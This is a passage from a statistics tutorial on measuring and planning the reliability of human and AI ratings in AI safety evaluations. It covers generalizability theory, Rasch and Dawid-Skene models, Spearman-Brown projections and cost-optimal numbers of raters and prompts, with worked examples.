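A facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. A practical test is whether a repeat of the evaluation would use the same conditions. Prompts are fixed if a developer has a definitive list of requests that its model must refuse. They are random if they are a sample of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), since attackers will write new ones.

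In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang analyze a case in which two trained raters scored 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren on eight scales, such as organization and spelling. Whether the scales are fixed or a sample is debatable. They are fixed if they cover everything that matters about a text, but teachers of a second language might have chosen other scales, with more detail on grammar, which would make these eight a sample. The same question applies to the headings in a harm rubric, because a different team would probably have drawn up different ones.

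Whether a facet is fixed or random matters because fixing it moves its interaction with the object of measurement from error to signal. In NCME's writing test with three prompts and two raters, the signal is 0.25 and the error that affects students' ranking is 0.09 when prompts are random. The generalizability coefficient, which is the signal divided by the sum of the signal and this error, is 0.74. When prompts are fixed, the variance from students' strengths on those three prompts (0.15 / 3 = 0.05) counts as signal. The signal rises to 0.30, the error falls to 0.04 and the coefficient rises to 0.88, even though the ratings are the same. The higher coefficient describes how well the test ranks students on those three prompts, not on writing in general.

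Raters can also be treated as fixed if a developer has one permanent panel whose judgement defines its standard, but the result then holds only for that panel. If the raters are paid annotators who change over time, a fixed-rater analysis would leave out the error introduced by using a new set of people.

### Crossed and nested designs

Raters are nested within responses when each response has its own set of raters. Leniency and the remainder then merge into one term, as in the one-way ICC. In the first example, this term is 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.80. An analyst can add the two estimates from a crossed design to get the nested term, but cannot recover them from the nested term alone. This is the main reason to make a pilot crossed even if the full evaluation will be nested.

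Prompts can also be nested within models, because red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its failures) often write new attacks for each model. The prompt and model-by-prompt components then merge, so a model that happened to face weak attackers looks safer than it is. With the figures from the writing test, the prompt-related error in comparing two models rises from 0.15 to 0.21 per prompt.

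### Incomplete assignments and missing identifiers

The standard calculation from mean squares does not apply when raters overlap on only some items, as they do in many large projects. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in British examination marking (*Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*).

An incomplete design can still separate leniency from the remainder if raters share enough responses. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) gives the example of six assistants and 60 videos, where each assistant scores 20 videos and each video gets two scores. When Ann and Ben score the same videos, the average gap between their scores shows which of them is stricter. If Ben also shares videos with Carla, the analyst can compare Ann with Carla through him. But if Ann and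 Ben share videos only with each other, and Carla and Dan do the same, the analyst can compare the two pairs only by their overall averages, which also depend on which videos each pair happened to get.

The same paper tested estimation methods on simulated data with pools of 3, 5 or 10 raters, two or three ratings per subject and up to 80 per cent of the possible ratings missing. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood took a few seconds and gave accurate intraclass correlations in every condition. The older one-way analysis, which does not account for who gave each rating, systematically underestimated consistency. These results hold when ratings are missing because the researchers chose at random which ones to collect. If raters skip responses that upset them, the missing scores probably differ from the rest, and changing software alone cannot correct for that.

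Without rater IDs that stay the same across responses, an analyst cannot separate leniency from the remainder, even in a crossed design. In the example with five raters and 100 responses, deleting the IDs leaves a variance of 0.80 within responses. The estimate for responses falls to (2.65 − 0.80) / 5 = 0.37, because a one-way analysis wrongly assumes that leniency has added to the differences between responses. Treating the 500 ratings as independent is a worse mistake, because it puts the rating error in the model's average at 0.04 points when the five raters' leniency makes it about 0.18. Giving each rater an anonymous code would have prevented these errors.

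### Negative estimates and ways of fitting the model

Estimating a variance from mean squares can give a negative number, which a true variance can never be. If the mean square for raters in the example had been 0.55, the leniency component would have been (0.55 − 0.65) / 100 = −0.001. A negative estimate usually means the true value is small and chance has pushed the estimate below zero. This is a particular risk for the response component when nearly every response is safe.

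*Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* (Smith and Kline, 2025) analyses the dataset on butterfat from cows that Charles Henderson used in 1953 to extend the mean-square approach to uneven data. The estimated variance component is −164 for the herd-by-sire interaction and 4,531 for herds. The paper's table attributes 30 per cent of the variance to this interaction, but that share belongs to the error. Henderson's method handles empty cells with simple arithmetic, but it treats every facet as random, and Brennan advised against attaching standard errors to its results when the data are uneven.

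Analysts normally set a negative variance estimate to zero before calculating reliability. In designs with many components, each estimate is used to calculate others, so replacing a negative value too early would distort the rest. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* keeps negative values while solving for the remaining components and replaces them with zero only when reporting. A large negative value deserves investigation because it may mean that the statistical model is wrong.

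Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the non-negative variance components that make the observed scores most probable, correcting for the fact that the grand mean is an estimate. It uses whatever ratings exist, so it can handle missing ones. In the `lme4` package for R, the model for the first example can be fitted with one line: `lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | response) + (1 | rater))`. When the data are complete and the mean-squares method gives no negative estimates, the two methods give the same results.

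Bayesian fitting starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and returns a range of plausible values for each component. Ten Hove and colleagues used priors that allow a wide range but favour values near zero. They found this approach slower than maximum likelihood and, with only 30 subjects, less accurate at estimating absolute agreement. However, a team can use the prior to include what it knows from earlier projects, which helps most when there are few raters.

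### Why three raters say little about leniency

The leniency component is the variance of a set of rater averages, so its precision depends on how many raters there are. Suppose studies with different numbers of raters each had 100 responses and each produced an estimate of 0.15. If leniency follows a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are:

| Raters | Interval for the leniency variance |
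|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 to 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 to 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.07 to 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.09 to 0.28 |

The upper limit for three raters is larger than a five-point scale permits, since averages between 1 and 5 cannot have a variance above 4. Collecting more responses barely narrows the interval. With a million responses, the interval for three raters would still run from 0.04 to 5.9. Three raters also have a 39 per cent chance of producing an estimate below half the true value. If the members of a small panel happen to be equally strict, a team can conclude that differences in leniency are not a problem, even though the next three raters it hires may differ considerably in strictness.

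Ten Hove and colleagues analysed real scores for 29 student clinicians, each rated by two people from a pool of six. They estimated the variance in leniency between raters at 1.09, with an interval from −0.55 to 2.73. A variance can't be negative, but the lower limit is because the method assumes symmetrical uncertainty. With so few raters the uncertainty is lopsided, so the upper limit is probably too low as well.

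Many safety pilots would do better with ten people rating 30 responses each than with three people rating 100 each. For panels of around five, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, recommend modelling the individual raters rather than the population they came from. That is reasonable for a fixed panel, but an evaluator who will hire new raters needs to know the population variance, and estimating it requires a larger panel.

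### Yes/no labels

The calculations so far assume that the gaps between adjacent scores are equal. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this assumption usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly even steps. Yes/no labels need more care because their variance components depend on the scale the analyst uses to measure them.

One scale is the probability $p$ that a rater flags a response. The other is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, on which effects can add up without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1. How much a given step in log-odds changes the probability depends on the starting probability. An increase of one unit raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises 1 per cent only to 2.7 per cent.

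Suppose half the responses in a set lie one unit above the set's average on the log-odds scale and half lie one unit below. Half the raters are half a unit more inclined to flag than average, and half are half a unit less inclined. Raters and responses do not interact on this scale. The table shows the shares of variance on the log-odds scale, and on the probability scale for two sets of prompts, one where raters flag half the responses and one where they flag 3 per cent.

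| Source | Log-odds | Probability, 50% flagged | Probability, 3% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 80% | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| Raters | 20% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Response by rater | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Chance in a single label | not counted | 76.8% | 97.3% |

The last row is the variance added because each label must be 0 or 1. When a response has probability $p$ of being flagged, the difference between its label and $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$ (0.21 for a 30 per cent chance). The small interaction in the last column comes from the change of scale. When the probability of a flag is low, a strict rater and a risky response together raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

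All three columns describe the same responses and raters in log-odds terms, but the share of variance from responses ranges from 1.7 to 80 per cent. Some software also adds a fixed variance of about 3.29 on the log-odds scale to represent chance in the label, which would make the share 22 per cent. A reported share for yes/no labels means little unless the researcher names the scale and states whether the share includes this fixed variance.

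The probability scale is the relevant one for estimating the percentage of responses that people would call unsafe. The log-odds scale is better for checking whether a panel's strictness differs between ordinary and hostile prompts, because the flagging rate distorts the comparison less. Generalized linear mixed models fit random effects on scales such as log-odds. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, uses these models to split the variance in AI benchmark results.

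### The many-facet Rasch model

A G study estimates how much raters differ in general. The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates how strict each particular rater is and adjusts the scores accordingly. For a rubric with several questions, where higher scores mean safer, it is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_i - \alpha_r - \delta_q - \tau_k$$

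where $\theta_i$ is the safety of the response, $\alpha_r$ the severity of the rater, $\delta_q$ the difficulty of getting a high score on question $q$, and $\tau_k$ the threshold between neighbouring scores. If an average rater is equally likely to give a response a 3 or a 4, a rater one unit more severe, choosing between those two scores, gives the 4 only 27 per cent of the time.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this model to human ratings of AI output. The correction is useful when raters have scored different batches, but it needs overlap between raters and a fair number of scores from each. With the components from the first example, 100 scores are enough to estimate a rater's strictness to within about 0.08 points. With five scores, the estimate is good to within about 0.36 points at best. That is nearly as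 large as the typical difference between raters, so a correction based on five scores would add about as much error as it removed.

The model also measures severity only relative to the panel's average, which it normally sets to zero. It can therefore adjust for differences between harsh and mild raters but cannot detect that the whole panel is harsh. It does not adjust for the remainder, which was the largest component in the first example.

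The model makes strong assumptions. According to Mignemi and colleagues, it assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that all questions separate good from bad equally well, and it usually keeps a rater's severity constant across subjects. Their own version lets severity vary between subjects, allows the previous subject to influence the next score, and lets raters become more or less consistent as they work. Fitting it takes far more data than most safety evaluations collect. Rather than loosen the model, followers of the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as evidence of a faulty rubric or rater.

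*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found a problem with a rating scale that was not visible from an agreement coefficient. The study used a corpus of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech on ten questions, and had nine language models answer the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. The models agreed well on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds between the answers were out of order, so a step up the scale did not reliably require a more hateful comment. The human ratings had shown a similar fault on the question about genocide, and the corpus's creators had responded by reducing that question's five answers to two.

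The word "severity" can mislead here. In this corpus, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits the model separately to human and AI raters of summaries, uses the word in its more familiar sense, where severe raters give low marks.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 model is a common choice for categories with no numerical order, or for yes/no labels where missing a harm is a different mistake from raising a false alarm. It assumes that each response has an unobserved true label and that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that she gives each label when the truth is "safe" and when it is "unsafe".

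To fit the model, the expectation-maximization algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses these labels to estimate the prevalence of harm and each rater's confusion matrix. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each response is unsafe, giving careless raters less influence. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

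The competent raters in the kappa example catch 90 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2 per cent of safe ones, in a batch where 1 per cent of responses are unsafe. If two of these raters see a response and both flag it, the probability that it is unsafe is 95 per cent. If only one flags it, the probability is 4 per cent. If two out of three flag it, the probability is 68 per cent, but a majority vote would record it only as "unsafe".

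These probabilities assume that raters make mistakes independently, given the true label. A recipe for bath bombs may fool two hurried raters at once, and the model would then count their shared mistake as two independent pieces of evidence. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that AI annotators violate the assumption because they share training data. People who share a gap in their knowledge also violate it.

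The basic model also has no term for item difficulty, so it treats a rater as equally likely to miss a subtle harm and a blatant one. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds effects for how hard each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad, and how easy it is to guess. A simpler alternative, GLAD, gives each rater one ability and each item one difficulty. But *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that GLAD assumes symmetrical errors. This is a poor fit when raters miss one harm in ten and flag one safe response in fifty.

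Two raters are too few to fit the basic model from their labels alone. For yes/no labels, two raters produce four possible combinations, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each rater. With three raters, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Extra information can make up for having too few raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two AI annotators and started the algorithm from 400 human labels, with priors that favoured accurate annotators, so its results depend heavily on those choices. *VGGSounder* (2025), which collected labels for sounds in videos, fixed the answers for a trusted subset with five independent annotations each.

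Such a subset is especially valuable when harms are rare. If 1 per cent of a random batch of 1,000 responses are unsafe, only ten responses can be used to estimate how often a rater misses harm. Even if the true labels were known, the estimate for a rater who detects 90 per cent of unsafe responses would have a standard error of more than nine percentage points. A trusted subset therefore needs many more unsafe responses than ordinary use would supply, and the analyst has to correct for this oversampling when estimating how common harm is.

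## Calculating how many raters are needed

A decision study, or D study, uses the variance components from a G study to predict how reliable scores would be with a different number of raters or prompts. It needs no new ratings. The evaluator divides the variance from each source of error by the number of raters or prompts in the planned design and adds the results. Which sources she includes depends on whether she needs only the order of the scores to be right or also their levels.

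### Error in the ranking and error in the level

Relative error is error that can change the order of the objects. If the same $K$ raters score every response, a strict rater lowers every average by the same amount and the order stays as it was, so only the remainder counts. Absolute error is error in the level of a score, and the strict rater adds to that:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_e}{K} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2_\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e}{K}$$

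Here $\sigma^2_\delta$ is the relative error variance and $\sigma^2_\Delta$ the absolute error variance. Each has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is for rankings, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, is for levels:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_\delta} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

In this simple design they are the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs for the mean of $K$ raters under other names. With the components from the earlier pilot (0.40 for responses, 0.15 for leniency and 0.65 for the remainder), they come out as follows:

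| Raters | Eρ² (ranking) | Φ (level) | Typical error in a response's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.89 points |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.52 points |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.40 points |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.28 points |

A coefficient of 0.80 requires an error variance of 0.10, because 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. Ranking therefore requires 0.65 / 0.10 = 6.5 raters, rounded up to seven, and measuring levels requires 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. With these variance components, the three to five raters commonly used are too few for either purpose.

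If each response has its own set of raters, the evaluator needs eight raters per response even for ranking. A response that happens to get strict raters ranks lower as a result, so differences in leniency affect the order. NCME states the general result that relative and absolute error are equal in a nested design.

In designs with more facets, relative error includes every variance component that combines the object of measurement with something else, and absolute error includes every component except the object's own. NCME's writing test with three prompts and two raters has a relative error of 0.09, which gives an Eρ² of 0.74, and an absolute error of 0.12, which gives a Φ of 0.68.

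The gap between the two coefficients can be much wider. For the hypothetical panel whose members differ mainly in strictness (variances of 0.6 for responses, 0.8 for leniency and 0.1 for everything else), the mean of three raters has an Eρ² of 0.95 but a Φ of only 0.67. A high Eρ² is therefore not evidence that the scores are at the right level. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study in which laypeople scored answers to creativity tests, reports both coefficients and gives the formulas for other numbers of raters and items.

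### The Spearman-Brown formula

An evaluator who has only a published reliability for single ratings can still estimate how many raters she needs. Write $\rho_1$ for the reliability of one rating, with signal variance $S$ and error variance $E$, so that $\rho_1 = S/(S+E)$. Averaging $K$ ratings divides the error by $K$:

$$\rho_K = \frac{S}{S + E/K} = \frac{KS}{KS + E} = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}$$

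The last step divides top and bottom by $S+E$. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910, long before generalizability theory, and it is the special case of a D study with one facet. Solving it for $K$ gives the number of raters for a target reliability $\rho^*$:

$$K = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1(1-\rho^*)}$$

For a target reliability of 0.80, the number of raters needed per response is four times the ratio of error to signal in one rating. In the rare-harm example, raters flagged 3 per cent of responses and a single label had a reliability of 0.31, so each response needs nine raters. When raters flagged half the responses, the reliability was 0.92 and one rater was enough. The number needed therefore depends as much on the batch of responses as on the raters.

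The formula assumes that new raters resemble the old ones and that their errors are independent, so it overstates the gain from adding raters when they share a gap in their knowledge.

Researchers often report the reliability of a single rating for a dataset that contains only average ratings. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, call this the wrong unit of analysis. Their example is WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity of meaning. Everyone who benchmarks against it uses the mean of the 13 ratings. A single rating has a reliability of 0.59, which many researchers would consider poor, but the mean has a reliability of 0.95.

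To check the prediction, they collected the whole dataset two more times, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Krippendorff's alpha between the two collections was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the means of 13 ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, using only two ratings per pair, closely predicted the measured reliability for means of up to 13 ratings.

Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures, because the single-rating figure describes the labelling process and the averaged figure describes the data people use. That seems right for safety ratings. If a company averages five ratings to score a response, the reliability of the average is the relevant number, but the five-rater figure would be misleading if the company trains a model on individual labels or if one moderator will make each decision alone. The formula applies only to means. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent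 for majority votes on yes/no labels, so a team that uses votes has to collect the data twice or simulate a second collection by resampling the ratings it has.

### When models are the objects

More raters always help when the object is a single response, and with enough of them the coefficient approaches 1. When the object is a model, the choice of prompts sets a ceiling. If $R$ raters all score every model's answers to $N$ prompts, the coefficient for ranking the models is

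$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{N} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mr}}{R} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{NR}}$$

Suppose there are 200 prompts and the variance components are 0.010 for models, 0.20 for model by prompt, 0.004 for model by rater and 0.30 for the remainder.

| Raters, each scoring everything | Eρ² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0.91 |

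Models do well on some prompts and badly on others, which leaves an error of 0.20 / 200, or 0.001, that adding raters cannot reduce. The coefficient therefore cannot exceed 0.010 / 0.011, or 0.91. Reaching 0.90 with these prompts requires 50 raters, and reaching 0.95 requires more prompts.

Educational testers know this ceiling well. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, a 2025 study of the Advanced Placement Chinese exam, 30 American college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two experienced human raters and seven AI models scored all 120 pieces from 0 to 6. With two prompts of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the AI raters.

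The study's variance components for human raters give these coefficients for other designs:

| Prompts of each type | One rater | Two raters | Three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With one prompt of each type, reliability cannot exceed 0.78, so an exam board could not reach 0.80 by adding raters. One rater with four prompts of each type does about as well as two raters with two prompts of each type, and both designs take eight ratings per student. The exam board would probably prefer to add the second rater, because using four prompts of each type doubles the time students spend writing. A language model can answer extra prompts in seconds, which favours adding prompts instead of raters.

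The agreement between the human raters overstated how reliable the scores were. The correlation between two raters marking the same piece was 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails. When the researchers counted the choice of prompt as a source of error, the reliability coefficient for one rater and one prompt fell to 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails.

The AI raters differed less in strictness than the humans did, but they disagreed more about which students were better, so their rankings were less reliable. For the emails, adding a second AI rater to a team of one human and one AI lowered the coefficient, because AI scores then made up two-thirds of the average. The AI raters ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are now several generations old, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.71 is weak evidence about current models. The human figures are also limited, because they come from only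 two people.

### Ratings per item and the size of the pool

"We used three raters" can mean that three people scored each response or that the project had three raters in total. Ten Hove and colleagues use separate symbols for the number of ratings each item receives, $K$, and the total number of raters, $R$. $K$ equals $R$ only if every rater scores every item.

They reduce different errors. If a team shares out the work evenly, the rating error in one model's average over $N$ responses is

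$$\frac{\sigma^2_r}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{NK}$$

The leniency error shrinks as more people take part, and the residual error shrinks as the total number of ratings, $NK$, grows. The table uses the pilot's components (0.15 and 0.65) and 200 responses.

| Ratings per response, K | People in the pool, R | Ratings in all | Standard error of the model's average, from rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 600 | 0.23 |
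| 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 30 | 600 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 40 | 200 | 0.08 |

Forty people who each rate five responses give a more accurate average than ten people who each rate all 200, even though the forty produce only a tenth as many ratings. Most of the ten people's ratings only reduce a residual error that was already tiny.

Much the same happens when ranking models. In the example with 200 prompts, ten people who scored everything reached 0.87. A pool of 30, with three of them scoring every model's answer to each prompt, reaches 0.86 with less than a third of the ratings. The same three people must score all the models on a given prompt, or differences in leniency will affect the ranking again. The gain is smaller in NCME's writing test. Giving each of the three prompts its own pair of raters raises the number of people from two to six and Eρ² from 0.74 to 0.76, with the same number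 of ratings.

However, a large pool is a slight disadvantage for ranking individual responses. When two responses have different raters, part of the gap between their scores comes from differences in rater leniency. If the team assigns raters at random, the leniency error in the ranking is $\sigma^2_r(1/K - 1/R)$. With three ratings per response, this error is zero when the same three people rate everything and approaches $\sigma^2_r/3$ as the pool grows. Using the pilot's variance components, Eρ² falls from 0.65 with a pool of three to 0.62 with six and 0.60 with thirty.

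*Preliminary testing of the reliability and feasibility of SAGE*, a study of a system for scoring how health policy documents use research, used a coefficient that accounts for this effect with a multiplier, which approaches zero as the overlap between documents' raters increases. A safety team that wants both accurate labels and an accurate model average should usually accept the small loss and use the larger pool, particularly if raters score enough responses for the analyst to correct for their strictness.

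### Finding the cheapest design

Several combinations of prompts and raters reach the same coefficient. *Minimizing the number of observations* (1988) presents a method for finding the one with the fewest ratings per subject. For the models above and a target of 0.80, that combination is four raters and 184 prompts, or 736 ratings per model if every rater rates every prompt. But the combination with the fewest ratings may not cost the least. *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources* (1989) points out that investigators are limited by money, time and expertise.

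If the only cost is $c$ per rating, a budget of $B$ buys $NR = B/c$ ratings per model however the evaluator divides them. The remainder term $\sigma^2_e/(NR)$ is then fixed, so she needs to minimise only $\sigma^2_{mp}/N + \sigma^2_{mr}/R$. Replacing $R$ with $B/(cN)$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{R} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{\sigma^2_{mr}}$$

In the cheapest design, spending on prompts and raters is proportional to the error each contributes. For the models, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.004, or 50 prompts per rater. The remainder is the largest component but does not affect the ratio. Li (2024), in *New roles of Lagrange multiplier method in generalizability theory*, credits the approach to Marcoulides and Goldstein and derives similar rules for evaluations in which different students rate each teacher.

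The calculated number of raters is rarely a whole number. *The optimum allocation of measurements in balanced random effects models* (1991) gives an example with a budget of $3,000, where it costs $80 for one rater to mark every examinee's answer to one question. The error components are 3.421 for questions, 1.140 for raters and 11.850 for the remainder. The rule gives 10.6 questions and 3.5 raters. Among the whole-number designs within budget, twelve questions with three raters and nine questions with four raters are almost tied for the smallest error, and each costs $2,880. Whoever runs the exam can choose between them on practical grounds.

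Prompts and people also have costs of their own. Suppose an evaluator is comparing five models and pays $1 per rating, $100 to recruit and train each rater, and $20 to write and check each prompt. These designs all reach 0.80 with the components above and everyone rating everything:

| Raters | Prompts needed | Ratings in all | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 7,000 | $21,200 |
| 3 | 258 | 3,870 | $9,330 |
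| 4 | 184 | 3,680 | $7,760 |
| 5 | 153 | 3,825 | $7,385 |
| 6 | 137 | 4,110 | $7,450 |
| 10 | 110 | 5,500 | $8,700 |

A single rater could not reach the target with any number of prompts, because the model-by-rater error alone would be too large. Using five raters instead of four requires more ratings but lowers the total cost, because the evaluator needs 31 fewer prompts. The total cost is almost the same with five or six raters, so a small mistake there is harmless, but using only two raters nearly triples it.

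Splitting the work among a pool of raters is better still. If three people from a pool of ten rate all five answers to each prompt, the evaluation needs 143 prompts and costs about $6,000.

Stanford AIMS Lab sets up the same optimisation with cheap items and expensive raters, on the grounds that a new item costs only a call to a model. That holds for automatically scored benchmarks, but in a human safety evaluation people must also read the responses to each new prompt. In the five-rater design above, a prompt costs $20 to write and $25 to rate.

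### Choosing the target

The 0.80 target is a convention, and its practical meaning is not obvious. A coefficient can be interpreted by converting it to the probability that two randomly chosen objects would be ranked in the right order. If scores and errors are normally distributed, this probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{E\rho^2}$. The last column gives the number of raters needed per response, based on the pilot's variance components.

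| Eρ² | Pairs in the right order | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 2 |
| 0.70 | 82% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 7 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 15 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 31 |

Two raters are enough if the scores only decide which responses an expert looks at first, because the expert will catch the mistakes. Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.95 more than quadruples the cost and corrects about eight pairs in every hundred. The extra cost might be justified for a handful of high-stakes comparisons, but hardly for 50,000 training examples.

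For decisions about a level, it is better to begin with the largest error the evaluator can tolerate. If $s$ is the standard error she will accept for one response, she needs

$$K = \frac{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e}{s^2}$$

For a response's average score to fall within one point of its true score 95 per cent of the time, $s$ must be no more than about 0.51, which requires four raters. Getting within half a point requires 13 raters. This formula doesn't include the variance between responses, so having nearly identical responses doesn't sharply increase the number of raters needed, as it can with a reliability target. For a pass mark, the tolerable error depends on how close the score is likely to be to the mark.

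*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also starts from a target precision to calculate how many human labels to collect alongside AI ratings. It considers replacing people with AI ratings acceptable when the stakes are low and what is being rated is well defined, and names safety assessment as an area where expert ratings remain the standard.

### Uncertainty in the components

The figure of seven raters is based on estimates from a pilot with five raters and 100 responses. The pilot's 95 per cent confidence interval for the reliability of one rating runs from 0.29 to 0.48. A ranking with a reliability of 0.80 would take ten raters if the reliability of one rating is 0.29 and five if it is 0.48.

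The number of raters needed for accurate levels is less certain because it also depends on the variance in leniency, which had an interval from 0.05 to 1.29 with five raters. Even with the other two components held at their estimates, the requirement could be anywhere from 7 to 20 raters. A pilot like this therefore gives little support for a claim in a proposal that eight raters will achieve Φ = 0.80.

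*Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures* (2015), written for researchers who observe classrooms, uses simulation to generate confidence intervals for the reliability of a planned study that allow for the uncertainty in the preliminary one. A safety evaluator can do much the same by drawing many plausible sets of variance components, calculating the planned design's coefficient for each, and choosing a design that reaches the target in most of them. In the pilot example, seven raters reach 0.80 for ranking in about two-thirds of the draws, and ten raters do so in about 98 per cent. The three extra ratings per response are worth collecting if a failed evaluation would mean starting again.

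The software also has to produce trustworthy intervals from incomplete data. In *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, an earlier version of their 2025 simulation study, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark prefer maximum likelihood with simulated confidence intervals for continuous ratings. For yes/no ratings they prefer Bayesian estimation, which is more accurate but slow.

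A small estimate of rater variance is weak grounds for using a single rater if it comes from only a few raters, who may be alike by chance. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework*, a study of respiratory nurses, had five raters. Leniency and the interaction between nurse and rater each made up about 0.15 per cent of the variance, so the smallest design to reach 0.70 used a single rater giving 11 ratings a week. If that rater were unusually strict, there would be no other raters to offset her strictness.

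Konca and Mehler (2026) give a more cautious projection in *What Do Digital Traces Predict?*. German university students researched questions online, such as whether phone masts are a health risk, and trained raters scored their written answers. With three raters and one task, the generalizability coefficient was 0.39 for general quality, 0.40 for coherence and 0.10 for factual correctness. Konca and Mehler estimate that general quality and coherence would reach 0.70 with four tasks, while factual correctness would need about 22 tasks.

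The projection of 22 tasks is uncertain. Stable differences between students account for an estimated 8 per cent of the variance in factual correctness, with an interval from 0 to 20 per cent. If the true share were 20 per cent, fewer than ten tasks would be enough, but if it were zero, no number of tasks would be, because there would be no lasting difference between students to measure. The leniency share for general quality is estimated at 9 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 60 per cent. That interval is wide because only six people did the rating and four of them supplied 88 per cent of the scores. Konca and Mehler therefore offer the projections only as guidance for designing assessments.

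## More test items or more raters per item when comparing two models

A team comparing two models can collect its next thousand ratings on new prompts or on prompts that people have already rated. Published advice ranges from one rating per prompt to a hundred, mostly because the studies use ratings to measure different things. In the simplest case, people score both models' answers and the team compares the average scores.

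### What cancels in a paired comparison

Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts, and rater $r$ scores both answers to prompt $p$. Written with the seven components of the earlier design, her two scores differ by

$$X_{Apr} - X_{Bpr} = (\nu_A - \nu_B) + (\nu_{Ap} - \nu_{Bp}) + (\nu_{Ar} - \nu_{Br}) + (\nu_{Apr,e} - \nu_{Bpr,e})$$

The difficulty of the prompt, the rater's leniency and any special harshness she has about the prompt's subject affect both scores equally, so they cancel. The first bracket is the real difference between the models, and the other three are error. If $K$ people rate each of $N$ prompts and a pool of $R$ people shares the work evenly, the error variance of the average difference is

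$$\sigma^2_D = 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mr}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{NK}\right)$$

The factor of 2 is there because each model contributes its own error. The table assumes a pool of 20 raters and 1,000 ratings per model, and it uses the components from the D-study example (0.20 for model by prompt, 0.004 for model by rater and 0.30 for the remainder).

| Ratings per prompt, K | Prompts, N | Standard error of the difference |
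|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.095 |

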